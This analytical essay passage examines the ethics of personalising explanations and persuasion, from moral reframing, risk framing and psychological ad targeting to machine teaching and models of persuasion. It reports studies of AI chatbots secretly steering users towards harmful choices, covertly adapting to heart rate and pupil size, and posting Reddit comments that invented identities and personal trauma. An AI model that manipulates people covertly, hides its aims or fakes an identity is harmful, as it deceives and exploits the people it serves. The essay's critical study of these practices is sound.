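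Guessing someone's values from their politics is risky because liberals' and conservatives' values overlap. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages matched to each person's top value modestly raised concern about the climate and support for action, whatever the person's politics. Messages matched to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

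A city that inferred the man's loyalty from his postcode and age could therefore do worse than by sending him the generic letter. It would do better to ask him what he values. He might well say he cares most about sick people getting help in time, which is the reason the generic letter already gives.

### Reasons that bear on a person's own life

A city may owe people an explanation that addresses their values even if it changes no one's mind, so persuasive effect is a poor measure of whether the city should give one. A person who asks why something is happening usually wants to know how it affects the things they care about, and a list of facts chosen for the average resident may leave out the one that matters to them.

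English and Scottish law takes this view of medicine. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999. Women with diabetes have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour.

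Under that ruling, a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to. For example, a surgeon might have to tell a pianist about a slight chance of numb fingertips, though it would matter little to most other patients.

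The second part of the test requires tailoring, but only to add to what the doctor must disclose. With narrow exceptions, the doctor still has to mention whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know, even if it seems unlikely to interest this particular patient. The doctor also usually can't leave out a risk because it might put the patient off, which is more or less what Montgomery's obstetrician had done.

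The same reasoning applies to a letter about values, even though the city has already made its decision and the residents, unlike a patient, have no treatment to refuse. If the man values loyalty, then everything about the closure that bears on loyalty matters to him, including the facts that count against the closure. His older neighbours will have a longer ride to hospital, and the street will lose a place where people know one another. If the city raises loyalty only where it favours the hospital, it is using his values to win him over rather than helping him apply them.

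People can also learn something by arguing from someone else's values. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) included moral reframing in an educational programme partly as practice in empathy. A planner who has to explain the closure in terms of loyalty might notice a loss that the planning system never counted.

### Arguing from premises the explainer does not hold

The planners may not care about loyalty at all, and may think it makes no difference where an emergency patient lives. If so, when they write "we owe it to our neighbours", they are using a premise they don't believe, and the man has no way of knowing that.

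Many people feel uneasy about doing this. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals to choose a message to persuade conservatives to do more for the environment. About 73% chose the one written in conservative terms, mainly because they thought it would work better. Those who refused tended to say they wanted to stay true to their own values. On average, participants felt the message in liberal terms was more consistent with their integrity, whichever one they had chosen.

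The political philosopher John Rawls had already set conditions for this kind of argument in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He held that citizens should justify laws on fundamental matters with reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy of life. Some people think their faith forbids them to accept such a system. Rawls allowed others to argue with them from inside that faith, and called this reasoning from conjecture. A secular liberal might tell a devout neighbour that, on the neighbour's own understanding of God, faith has to be free, so the state shouldn't enforce it.

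Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Anyone who uses it must openly explain what they are trying to do and say that they don't assert the premises they argue from. He also thought the misunderstanding they hope to clear up might be partly their own.

He did not regard conjecture as public justification, which for him means giving reasons to everyone as citizens, rather than to particular people and groups "here and there until all are covered". He was concerned with a society's basic institutions, which don't include a clinic, but the same worry applies when neighbours each get a different letter. The city could address it by sending everyone the same full account, with the personal part added.

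In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, Schwartzman (2012) defended conjecture against the objections that it is insincere, that it imposes an outsider's ideas on another culture, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a doctrine they don't share. His answer to the first objection relies on disclosure. Someone who openly says that she doesn't hold a premise, and shows what she thinks follows from it, isn't deceiving anyone about her beliefs. According to Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Schwartzman responded to the objection about authority by suggesting that outsiders show how seriously they have studied the doctrine. That is a demanding standard for most politicians and for a city's communications office.

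Disclosing one's own view doesn't fully answer the sincerity objection, because a person can do so and still search another's scripture for whatever supports that view. Clayton and Stevens raised this problem in 2014, arguing that politicians and philosophers who reason from a faith they don't share will look disingenuous because they have fixed the conclusion in advance. They argued that religious citizens should persuade their fellow believers instead.

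Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, replied that almost everyone enters a debate with a view already formed, and that this is disingenuous only if they hide it. He argued that speakers must disclose their own beliefs and aims and be open to changing their minds, even about their liberal principles. His example is Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew who spoke in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution in Virginia. Sanders quoted Amos and Matthew to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and told the students that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible. Most probably kept their conservative views, but some praised his sincerity and a few were won over.

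Stevens and Clayton accept Wong's account of sincere conjecture but object that listeners may not believe an outsider who offers it. An outsider who explains to believers what their faith requires can seem biased, arrogant or ignorant, and "I don't share your belief, but if I did..." can sound like a polite way of calling the belief silly. Stevens and Clayton describe their objection as one of pragmatism, not principle. They may be right that a fellow believer usually persuades better, but that doesn't make an honest outsider manipulative. How much persuasiveness an outsider loses by being honest is an empirical question. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably change its effect, although those conversations relied on facts rather than borrowed values.

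Wong's second condition is harder for the city to meet. Officials can easily disclose that they didn't weigh loyalty, but they can't honestly claim to have an open mind about the closure if builders are already at work on the site. In that case they should say the decision is final, so the man doesn't mistake the explanation for an invitation to negotiate.

### Whose reason, and did it count?

Disclosure settles whether the city has been honest about its values, but the city could still mislead people about the reasons for its decision. A planner could truthfully write, "You care about loyalty, so you'll be pleased that the nurses are staying together," and leave the man believing that this was why the clinic closed.

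Neblo's *Motive Matters* gives a harsher example of the general problem. Someone opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, but defends this with arguments a reasonable person might hold. Neblo distinguishes people who disagree *for* good reasons from those who merely disagree *with* good reasons. Rebutting this man's arguments would be a waste of time, since his opposition never depended on them.

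An explainer who argues from a listener's values therefore has two questions to answer. Is it clear that the value is the listener's and not necessarily the explainer's own? And did the reason based on that value play a part in the decision? The reason need not have been decisive. The city considered both fewer deaths and lower costs, though either might have been enough by itself.

To win conservatives over to universal health insurance, Feinberg and Willer wrote an article arguing that having more uninsured people means having more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. It worked, at least somewhat. But presumably few people support universal insurance because the sick disgust them. A campaigner who supported it for other reasons and used the article without saying so would be hiding both her values and her reasons.

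The city could pass with a letter like this: "We chose the hospital because we expect three fewer deaths in every thousand emergencies, and because it saves money. We did not consider ties within the neighbourhood, which you told us matter to you. Those ties may also give you reason to care about both the lives saved and the longer journey your older neighbours will face." The man might accept all of this and still reply that loyalty, as he understands it, means keeping the clinic open.

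## Adapting to a person's personality, moods and biases

The man who prizes loyalty would defend that value if questioned, but few people would defend their biases, the regular errors they make when judging things like the size of a risk. An explainer who knows about a bias can word an explanation to prevent the error or to benefit from it. Moods present the same choice. A city that knows about the bereaved woman's grief could offer to explain its reasons whenever she feels ready, or it could write to her when she is least able to argue.

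### One risk in three wordings

A letter from the city could word the expected fall in deaths in at least three ways:

- "Of every 1,000 emergency patients, 12 die now and 9 would die with the hospital."
- "The hospital will mean 25% fewer deaths."
- "Three more people will die if the clinic stays."

All three follow from the same figures, but only the first gives both numbers and the size of the group. The second gives the 3 deaths avoided as a share of the original 12, but leaves out the 12. A fall from 12 to 9 deaths per million patients would also be 25%, though it would save a thousandth as many lives. The third gives a count without saying it is out of a thousand patients, so a resident might picture three people on her street. It also treats the hospital as the default, which makes keeping the clinic sound like the cause of the deaths.

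People often misjudge risks because they lose track of how large each group is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. A scan detects 8 of those 10 but also gives a false alarm to 95 of the other 990. Of the 103 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer, so the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 8%. Most people find this much harder to work out when they get the same facts as percentages (1% have cancer, the scan detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false alarm). Counts that preserve the size of each group, like those in the first version, are called natural frequencies. When the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared the two formats in 1995, people reasoned correctly on 16% of problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

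A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues is a better guide to the clinic figures, which don't require a calculation like that. It pooled 35 studies on ways of presenting health risks. Natural frequencies were again easier to understand than percentages. The review also compared relative reductions, such as "25% fewer", with absolute ones, such as "3 fewer per 1,000". People understood both about equally well, but they thought the relative reduction was larger, and it persuaded them more, by about 0.66 standard deviations. If the city writes only "25% fewer deaths", it can therefore expect people to agree more but not to understand more.

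It could exploit the error further by mixing relative and absolute figures. "A quarter fewer deaths for a journey 15 minutes longer" sounds like a good trade, while "three fewer deaths per thousand for a journey two and a half times as long" sounds like a closer call. The percentage is fine to include, and the nurse might want it to compare this closure with others, but the 12 and the 9 should appear next to it.

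The third wording relies on people's dislike of losses. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the programmes were described this way, 72% of the students chose the first. When the researchers instead told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

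A letter about deaths may not win people over. O'Keefe and Jensen pooled 165 comparisons in 2006 and found that messages about what people stand to lose were no more persuasive overall than messages about what they stand to gain. Messages about loss could still have a stronger effect on someone who has just lost a relative, and a campaign using a psychological profile would be counting on that. The city could avoid the problem by telling her that 9 patients in a thousand would die and 991 would live, compared with 12 and 988 now.

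### Guessing at personality and mood

Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure these with questionnaires, but a campaign can't expect millions of people to fill one in. Instead, it can start with a smaller group who have answered a questionnaire and shared their online activity. A statistical model learns which activity tends to go with which scores, then estimates the scores of people who never answered the questionnaire.

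Facebook Likes have been the best-known digital traces of personality. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm given 300 of a person's Likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Accuracy here means agreement with the person's own answers to a questionnaire, so a judgment that matches their illusions about themselves also counts as accurate.

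Language models can make similar guesses from a person's writing without special training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study by Peters and Matz in which two GPT models read Facebook posts. The models' estimates of personality correlated with people's own scores at 0.29 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 puts someone on the correct side of the average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That may be useful to a company with millions of customers, but a city writing to one woman would be wrong about her about 40% of the time.

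Other results range widely. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which reviews this research, lists some correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 and one set of results that were mostly zero or negative. In one study covered by *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), accuracy also varied between demographic groups, so messages would be poorly tailored more often for some groups than for others. Newer models may do better, but a handful of posts contains limited information about a person.

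Moods are harder still because they change. Researchers have linked phone and watch records of movement, sleep and heart rate to depression or stress, but the links often don't hold for new people. *PULSE* (2026) cites a test of 18 algorithms on four sets of phone data. Many attempts to train on one set and detect depression in another did little better than chance. Models fitted to people in a particular country can do much better. The poor results may be partly because many studies use small groups of rather similar people, as *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) points out.

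The signals are also ambiguous. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) notes that a change in sleep or heart rate may come from stress, a person's surroundings or a deliberate change of habits. If the bereaved woman's watch shows that she has slept badly for a week, the cause may be grief or noisy neighbours.

### Selling to introverts

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica made psychological targeting notorious. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by targeting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and shut down in 2018 after investigations opened in several countries. A British parliamentary committee called targeting that plays on voters' fears and prejudices "more invasive than obviously false information". But Nix's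 claims are poor evidence that the method worked, because he was selling it.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provided much better evidence. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Advertisers couldn't select Facebook users by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a stand-in. In a database of users who had taken a personality test, they looked for things whose fans were unusually introverted, such as the science fiction series *Stargate*, or unusually extraverted, such as the page "Making People Laugh".

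In the first two campaigns, each audience saw either an ad written for people like them or one written for their opposites. The first sold beauty products to introverted and extraverted women, and the second offered a crossword app to people high or low in openness. The third promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. It compared the company's usual ad, which promised intense action, with one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

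The last two columns of the table give purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached.

| Product | Trait | People reached | With the matched ad | With the other ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

Matz and colleagues summarized this as up to 50% more purchases. That is a relative figure, like "25% fewer deaths", and in the beauty campaign it comes to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. A retailer may still be delighted, since a second ad costs little to write. But most people in every group ignored the ads, and buying a lipstick is very different from changing one's mind about a hospital.

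The detailed results are also more mixed than the headline finding. In the beauty campaign, matching affected purchases but not clicks. In the crossword campaign, the whole benefit came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A more fundamental objection is that nobody assigned the ads at random. The researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected who in that audience saw it, and such software tends to show ads to people it predicts will respond. Suppose it showed the quiet beauty ad mainly to *Stargate* fans who often shop online, and the loud ad mainly to fans who rarely do. The quiet ad would sell more to introverts even if its wording made no difference. Researchers call this divergent delivery. The American Marketing Association's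 *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes how it was demonstrated in a live advertising test, and warns marketers that platforms' own tests don't support the same causal conclusions as randomised experiments.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson made this objection to the 2017 campaigns in a published letter the following year. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point about the first two campaigns, where each ad went to both audiences, because a better ad should have done better with both. But the software could still have found keener customers for each ad in its matching audience. The crossword ad for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience and only 8,926 in the other, a gap one would not expect if people had been shown ads at random. The third campaign is weaker evidence because it had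 no extraverted audience for comparison, so its puzzle ad may have appealed to extraverts as well.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, avoided the delivery problem by showing people the messages directly. ChatGPT wrote the messages, usually from a one-sentence instruction. Most of the seven experiments, which involved 1,788 people in total, tested whether people's traits predicted which messages they preferred, for example whether extraverts preferred the extravert's phone ad to the introvert's. Of 33 such tests, including some with moral values and political views, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In one experiment with 471 people, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities, and this made no detectable difference to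 their preferences.

Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad based on their most pronounced trait, as measured by questionnaires they had completed months earlier. People who saw the tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.31 standard deviations more effective than others rated a generic ad, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of trainers, the experiment found no reliable difference.

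No participants paid for a trip to Rome, and their profiles came from questionnaires. A company that had to guess people's personalities would often write for the wrong trait and would probably lose much of the benefit. These experiments show that an AI can write ads that suit different personalities, which used to take a copywriter. We can't tell from them how much a profile adds to a good argument, but larger trials of political messages address this more directly.

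### When the adviser has a hidden aim

In 2017, Matz and colleagues pointed out that psychological targeting could direct people with early signs of depression towards help, but could also direct casino ads at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. The profile might be equally accurate in both cases.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advisers with different aims the same kind of profile. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options for purchases included a product that might not exist and a cheap one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them at length with GPT-4o,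 and rated them again.

One version of the AI had instructions to act in the person's interest. A second had secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established manipulation tactics. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the second version and 13% with the first. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either the second or third version. With the first, it was 28% according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched.

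Few people seem to have noticed. Of those who discussed purchases with the second version, 87% called it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when asked for their general impressions.

All three versions had the participants' personality scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. It also can't isolate the effect of the hidden aim, because the steering versions had instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with a person's traits. People mostly made better choices with the helpful version than with the others, even though it had the same scores. This supports the idea that the danger comes less from the profile than from how the explainer uses it. The choices were imaginary, though, and people may take more care when spending their own money.

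A much longer experiment suggests that hidden aims sometimes have very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

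Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Sabour and colleagues' participants had to discuss a choice between unfamiliar, unbranded options for at least ten turns, and nothing outside the conversation could help them. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and presumably used the chatbot mostly for other things. An adviser's hidden aim looks most dangerous when someone asks for help with the very decision it concerns and has nowhere else to check. The three residents are in roughly that position if the city's letter is all they have.

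### Heart rate and pupil size

Sensors could let an AI adjust its arguments as a person reacts to them, rather than relying only on a profile built from old posts. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which argued against opinions they had chosen to defend on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living.

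In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without saying so. In the other two, it received neither. The headset looked and felt the same throughout. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through, after one conversation of each kind.

Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions also shifted 0.57 points further (on a seven-point scale) towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements. They shifted at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

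These figures are very uncertain because the study had only 24 participants, recruited through university channels. The plausible range for the extra shift in opinion runs from 0.06 points, which is almost nothing, to 1.07. People found the chatbot less persuasive after they learned about the sensing, but they always learned about it halfway through the session, so the drop might be due to having a third and fourth argument with a machine rather than to the disclosure. This doesn't undermine the main comparison between conversations with and without sensing, since each half of the session included both.

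It is less clear why the sensing helped. The researchers didn't check whether the chatbot read people's feelings correctly, and a racing heart can accompany excitement as well as anger. They did find that the chatbot asked questions in about 68% of its replies with sensing on, compared with 92% without, so the sensing may have helped simply by making it sound more confident. An experiment that sometimes gave the chatbot a stranger's heart rate could help settle this.

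Disclosure didn't make the adaptation much easier to spot. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The bereaved woman could show the nurse a letter that appealed to her fear of loss, but she would have trouble describing an argument that changed with her pulse.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling anyone. People on this forum post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. Like the people reached by the Facebook campaigns, but unlike the participants in the other experiments, the forum's users had not agreed to take part in research.

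*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that for some of the experiment's comments, language models first inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history, then took this profile into account in the reply. The accounts also pretended to be people, and some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. In one comment, the AI said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

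The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. Users objected to the profiling, the invented identities and the lack of consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts were soon banned, the researchers' draft paper became unavailable to the public, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

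Reddit let the moderators release the AI's comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. They used a language model to label the comments, and people checked samples of the labels. About 43% of the comments claimed some identity for the writer, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which the AI could not have had. Around 44% used a vivid case as evidence that something was common, which exploits people's tendency to judge how often things happen by how easily examples come to mind. Only 1.4% ignored a known statistic in favour of a story.

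Jaidka and Ahmed present such cues as signs of a system built to persuade efficiently. They may be right, but people also argue from vivid cases, and the analysis didn't apply the same labels to human comments from the same threads. Earlier studies of the forum suggest that its human users appeal to authority much less often.

The analysis also found that 46% of comments referred to the identity of the person they were answering. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because the count included references that a writer with no profile of the person could have made, such as "teenagers" in a comment about mental health diagnoses and "American tourists" in one about the United States and Europe.

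The inferred profiles and the invented identities raise different objections. Users could object that the AI guessed their politics without asking, even if the argument they received was honest and suited them. Users who were persuaded by an invented person's experience were deceived, whether or not the AI knew anything about them. The experiment included both generic and profiled replies, but the released comments aren't labeled by type, so they can't be used to tell whether profiling made the arguments more persuasive.

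## Choosing among true accounts

The AI accounts on Reddit invented jobs and traumas, but an explainer can mislead people without inventing anything. Every explanation leaves out most of the facts, and the explainer chooses which to include. Even when listeners already have all the facts, the explainer can choose which interpretation to offer. Computer scientists have studied how to choose facts for a learner, and economists have studied how to choose interpretations.

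### A cut-off and two true cases

Suppose that after closing the clinic, the city offers some residents free transport to the hospital. A program scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and approves everyone who scores 0.50 or more. One resident has a score of 0.60 but doesn't know the cut-off, so she asks the transport office about past cases. She guesses that the cut-off is halfway between the highest rejected score and the lowest approved one.

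If the office tells her about two real cases, a refusal at 0.49 and an approval at 0.51, she puts the cut-off at 0.50 and applies. If it instead tells her about two other real cases, a refusal at 0.45 and an approval at 0.95, she puts the cut-off at 0.70 and doesn't apply.

By showing her one true refusal and one true approval, the office could lead her to estimate the cut-off anywhere from 0.25 (using cases at 0 and 0.50) to just under 0.75 (using cases just below 0.50 and at 1). To convince her that the cut-off was 0.80, it would have to lie about a case. A neighbour could correct her estimate by mentioning that he got transport with a score of 0.55, which would lower it from 0.70 to 0.50.

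The study of how best to choose examples for a learner, whether a person or a program, goes by the name of machine teaching. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, set out the problem in a form that comes to this:

Choose the examples D that minimise (c − t)² + k × (number of examples in D)

Here t is the conclusion the teacher wants, c is the conclusion the learner will draw from D, and k is the penalty the teacher puts on each extra example. If t is 0.50, the first term is zero for the pair of cases at 0.49 and 0.51, but 0.04 for the pair at 0.45 and 0.95. If t is 0.70, these values swap.

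Well-chosen examples can save a learner a lot of work. To find a cut-off to within 0.001, she needs roughly 1,000 examples if they arrive at random, or about 10 if she can choose which cases to ask about. A teacher who knows the cut-off can convey it that precisely with only two. But the learner then has to draw a firm conclusion from very few examples, which makes her easy to mislead.

### The same formula for an attack

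The formula doesn't require t to be true. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, applied the same structure to sabotage. In a training-set attack, an attacker tampers with the data a program learns from so that it learns something useful to him, as a spammer might do to a spam filter. The attacker minimises the distance between what the program learns and what he wants it to learn, plus the effort of tampering. Mei and Zhu pointed out that the teacher corresponds directly to the attacker, and the student to the program under attack.

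In one example, Mei and Zhu use records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 figures falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. They worked out how an attacker could hide the trend with the least effort. If effort means the total number of days added or removed, the best attack changes the figure for a single year.

Zhu and colleagues later classed such attacks as a special case of machine teaching. They arranged its uses by intention, from "angelic" ones such as personalised education to "adversarial" ones, though the mathematics is the same for both.

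Unlike Mei and Zhu's attacker, who falsifies data, the transport office only selects true cases. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if every example carries the correct label, and say that a lying teacher may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher has less room to mislead, which is why the office couldn't get the resident to 0.80. But by this definition the office is honest when it tells her about 0.45 and 0.95, even though she loses the transport she qualifies for as a result.

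Remembering that someone chose the examples could protect her, but only if she knows whether that person is trying to help or mislead her. Most work on machine teaching assumes that learners don't think about how their examples were chosen. Zhu and colleagues describe learners who do, and who can learn faster from a helpful teacher or defend themselves against an attacker. If she assumes that the office is trying to help, she will suppose that it picked those two cases because they were informative, and trust her estimate of 0.70 even more.

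### Why a profile helps

The resident's brother is more pessimistic. He assumes a score will be rejected until he hears of an approval, so he takes the lowest approved score as the cut-off. From the cases at 0.45 and 0.95, she infers a cut-off of 0.70, while he infers 0.95. To bring him to 0.70 as well, the office would have to tell him about an approval at 0.70. It therefore needs to know how each of them reasons. It could find out by asking them to guess the outcome for someone with a particular score, similar to a method Zhu and colleagues describe for probing a student.

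In this simple problem, knowing the listener is more useful for misleading people than for teaching them. An office that wanted to tell both people the truth wouldn't need a profile of either, because the cases at 0.49 and 0.51 would bring anyone whose guess fits the examples within 0.01 of the right answer.

That isn't true of every problem. Zhu and colleagues also consider a learner who estimates how steeply one quantity rises with another and, out of caution, pulls the estimate towards zero. From a single example (x, y) she concludes that the slope is xy / (x² + s), where a larger s means more caution. Suppose the true slope is 1 and s is 1. From the true example (1, 1) she infers a slope of only 0.5. From the false example (1, 2) she infers exactly 1, so a teacher who knows how cautious she is might exaggerate to get her to the truth. A learner with an s of 2 would infer only 0.67 from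 the same false example and would need (1, 3).

An honest teacher can also look for a stronger true example. From the example (10, 10), both learners infer a slope of at least 0.98. This won't always be possible, and Zhu and colleagues note that a single set of examples generally can't teach everyone perfectly. But a teacher whose learners aren't grasping the truth should at least look for better evidence before overstating what she has.

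Searching for the best examples takes a lot of computation. Even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the effort of composing a persuasive message, by a brain or a computer, as a key part of what makes persuasion hard. An official who writes letters by hand can't compare thousands of pairs of past cases for each resident, but a program could do so easily if it only had to find a good pair rather than the best one.

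### Persuading by interpretation

The resident might be safer if she could see every past case. But people with the same complete facts can still disagree about what the facts mean, and a persuader can exploit that. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built a theory of this kind of persuasion. In their theory the persuader can't hide or change any data. He can only offer an account of how the data came about, and the listener compares it with the account she already holds. She adopts the new one if

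P(data | new account) ≥ P(data | current account)

She picks the account that makes the data she has seen less surprising. For each account, she considers every way the world might be, asks how likely the account makes the data in that case, and averages the answers, weighted by how probable she thought each case was beforehand. She then updates her beliefs in the ordinary way, as if the account she picked were true.

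Suppose an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. All five in fact had the same chance of success. The investor doesn't know what that chance is, and before seeing the record she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her forecast after S successes in K relevant start-ups is therefore (S + 1) / (K + 2). If she counts all five start-ups, her forecast is 4/7, or 57%.

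The entrepreneur's friend wants the investor to back the next start-up. He tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups matter. The forecast is now 4/5, or 80%. She will believe him, because his account fits the record better. If one unknown chance of success governed all five start-ups, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. If there was a fresh start after the second failure, the probability is 1/12, or 8.3% (1/3 for the failures times 1/4 for the successes).

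The friend has reported every result correctly. His account is false in this example because Schwartzstein and Sunderam stipulate that nothing changed. In real life, he might not know that nothing had changed, and might even believe his own story. He has an advantage because he could look at the record before deciding where to put the break. A longer record can help him, since it offers more places to put one.

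A careful listener would trust an account less knowing that the persuader was free to choose it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't make this adjustment and never think of new accounts themselves. Those are strong assumptions about an investor with money at stake, though the main results still hold when listeners are somewhat warier of biased persuaders.

Uncomfortably, an adviser arguing against such a persuader can do better with a false account than with the true one. If the investor will consider any account, the friend can push her forecast as high as 99% even when an honest adviser tells her the true one. He can push it only to 76% if the adviser still wants her to end up at 57% but is willing to use a false account that fits the record better. So the adviser is tempted to exaggerate, as the teacher was. The theory doesn't count what happens to the adviser's credibility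 when the investor finds out.

### Pat, Oscar and the broker

A persuader can't get people to believe just anything. If he claims that the data prove something rare, he also implies that the data are rare, so his account fits them badly. Making one free throw doesn't show that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because lots of people make free throws.

How much an account can change someone's mind depends on what that person already believes, which is why private messages matter. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine a broker who wants Pat and Oscar to invest in a fund that did well last year. Each will invest if he thinks the fund is at least 50% likely to be good.

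Pat starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the fund is good. He thinks that good funds do well 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, which makes last year's good result 35% likely and raises his belief in the fund to 43%. If the broker told him that good funds always do well and bad ones never do, the result would be only 20% likely, and Pat would reject the story because it explains the result less well than his own. So the broker says that good funds always do well and bad ones do so about 19% of the time. This makes the result 35% likely, the same as in Pat's own account. The theory assumes that Pat accepts the broker's account when the two tie, so his belief rises to 57%.

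Oscar starts with a 40% belief that the fund is good, but he thinks one year's returns mean nothing because good and bad funds alike do well 64% of the time. Replacing that view takes a milder account, in which good funds always do well and bad ones do well 40% of the time. The table shows how strongly each man believes the fund is good after hearing each account.

| How often bad funds do well, according to the broker | Pat | Oscar |
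|---|---|---|
| The broker says nothing | 43%, doesn't invest | 40%, doesn't invest |
| About 19% of the time | 57%, invests | 40%, rejects the account |
| 40% of the time | 38%, doesn't invest | 62.5%, invests |

No single account persuades both men. The broker also can't publish both accounts and let each man choose. Pat would find the one meant for Oscar more convincing than his own, because it makes last year's result 52% likely rather than 35%. So the broker needs to talk to them separately and hope they don't tell each other what they heard.

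A public message can even lose a customer. If Pat had started at 25%, he would have reached 50% on his own and invested. The account that persuades Oscar would have brought Pat down to 45%, and he would not have invested.

This profile records only what each man believed beforehand and how he would read the result on his own, not his personality or mood. If the two men had shared either their starting belief or their reading, one message would have worked for both. In this theory, the benefits of tailoring and secrecy come entirely from differences between listeners. Giving everyone the same account would remove much of the broker's advantage, at least if Pat and Oscar read it.

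### A story for every outcome

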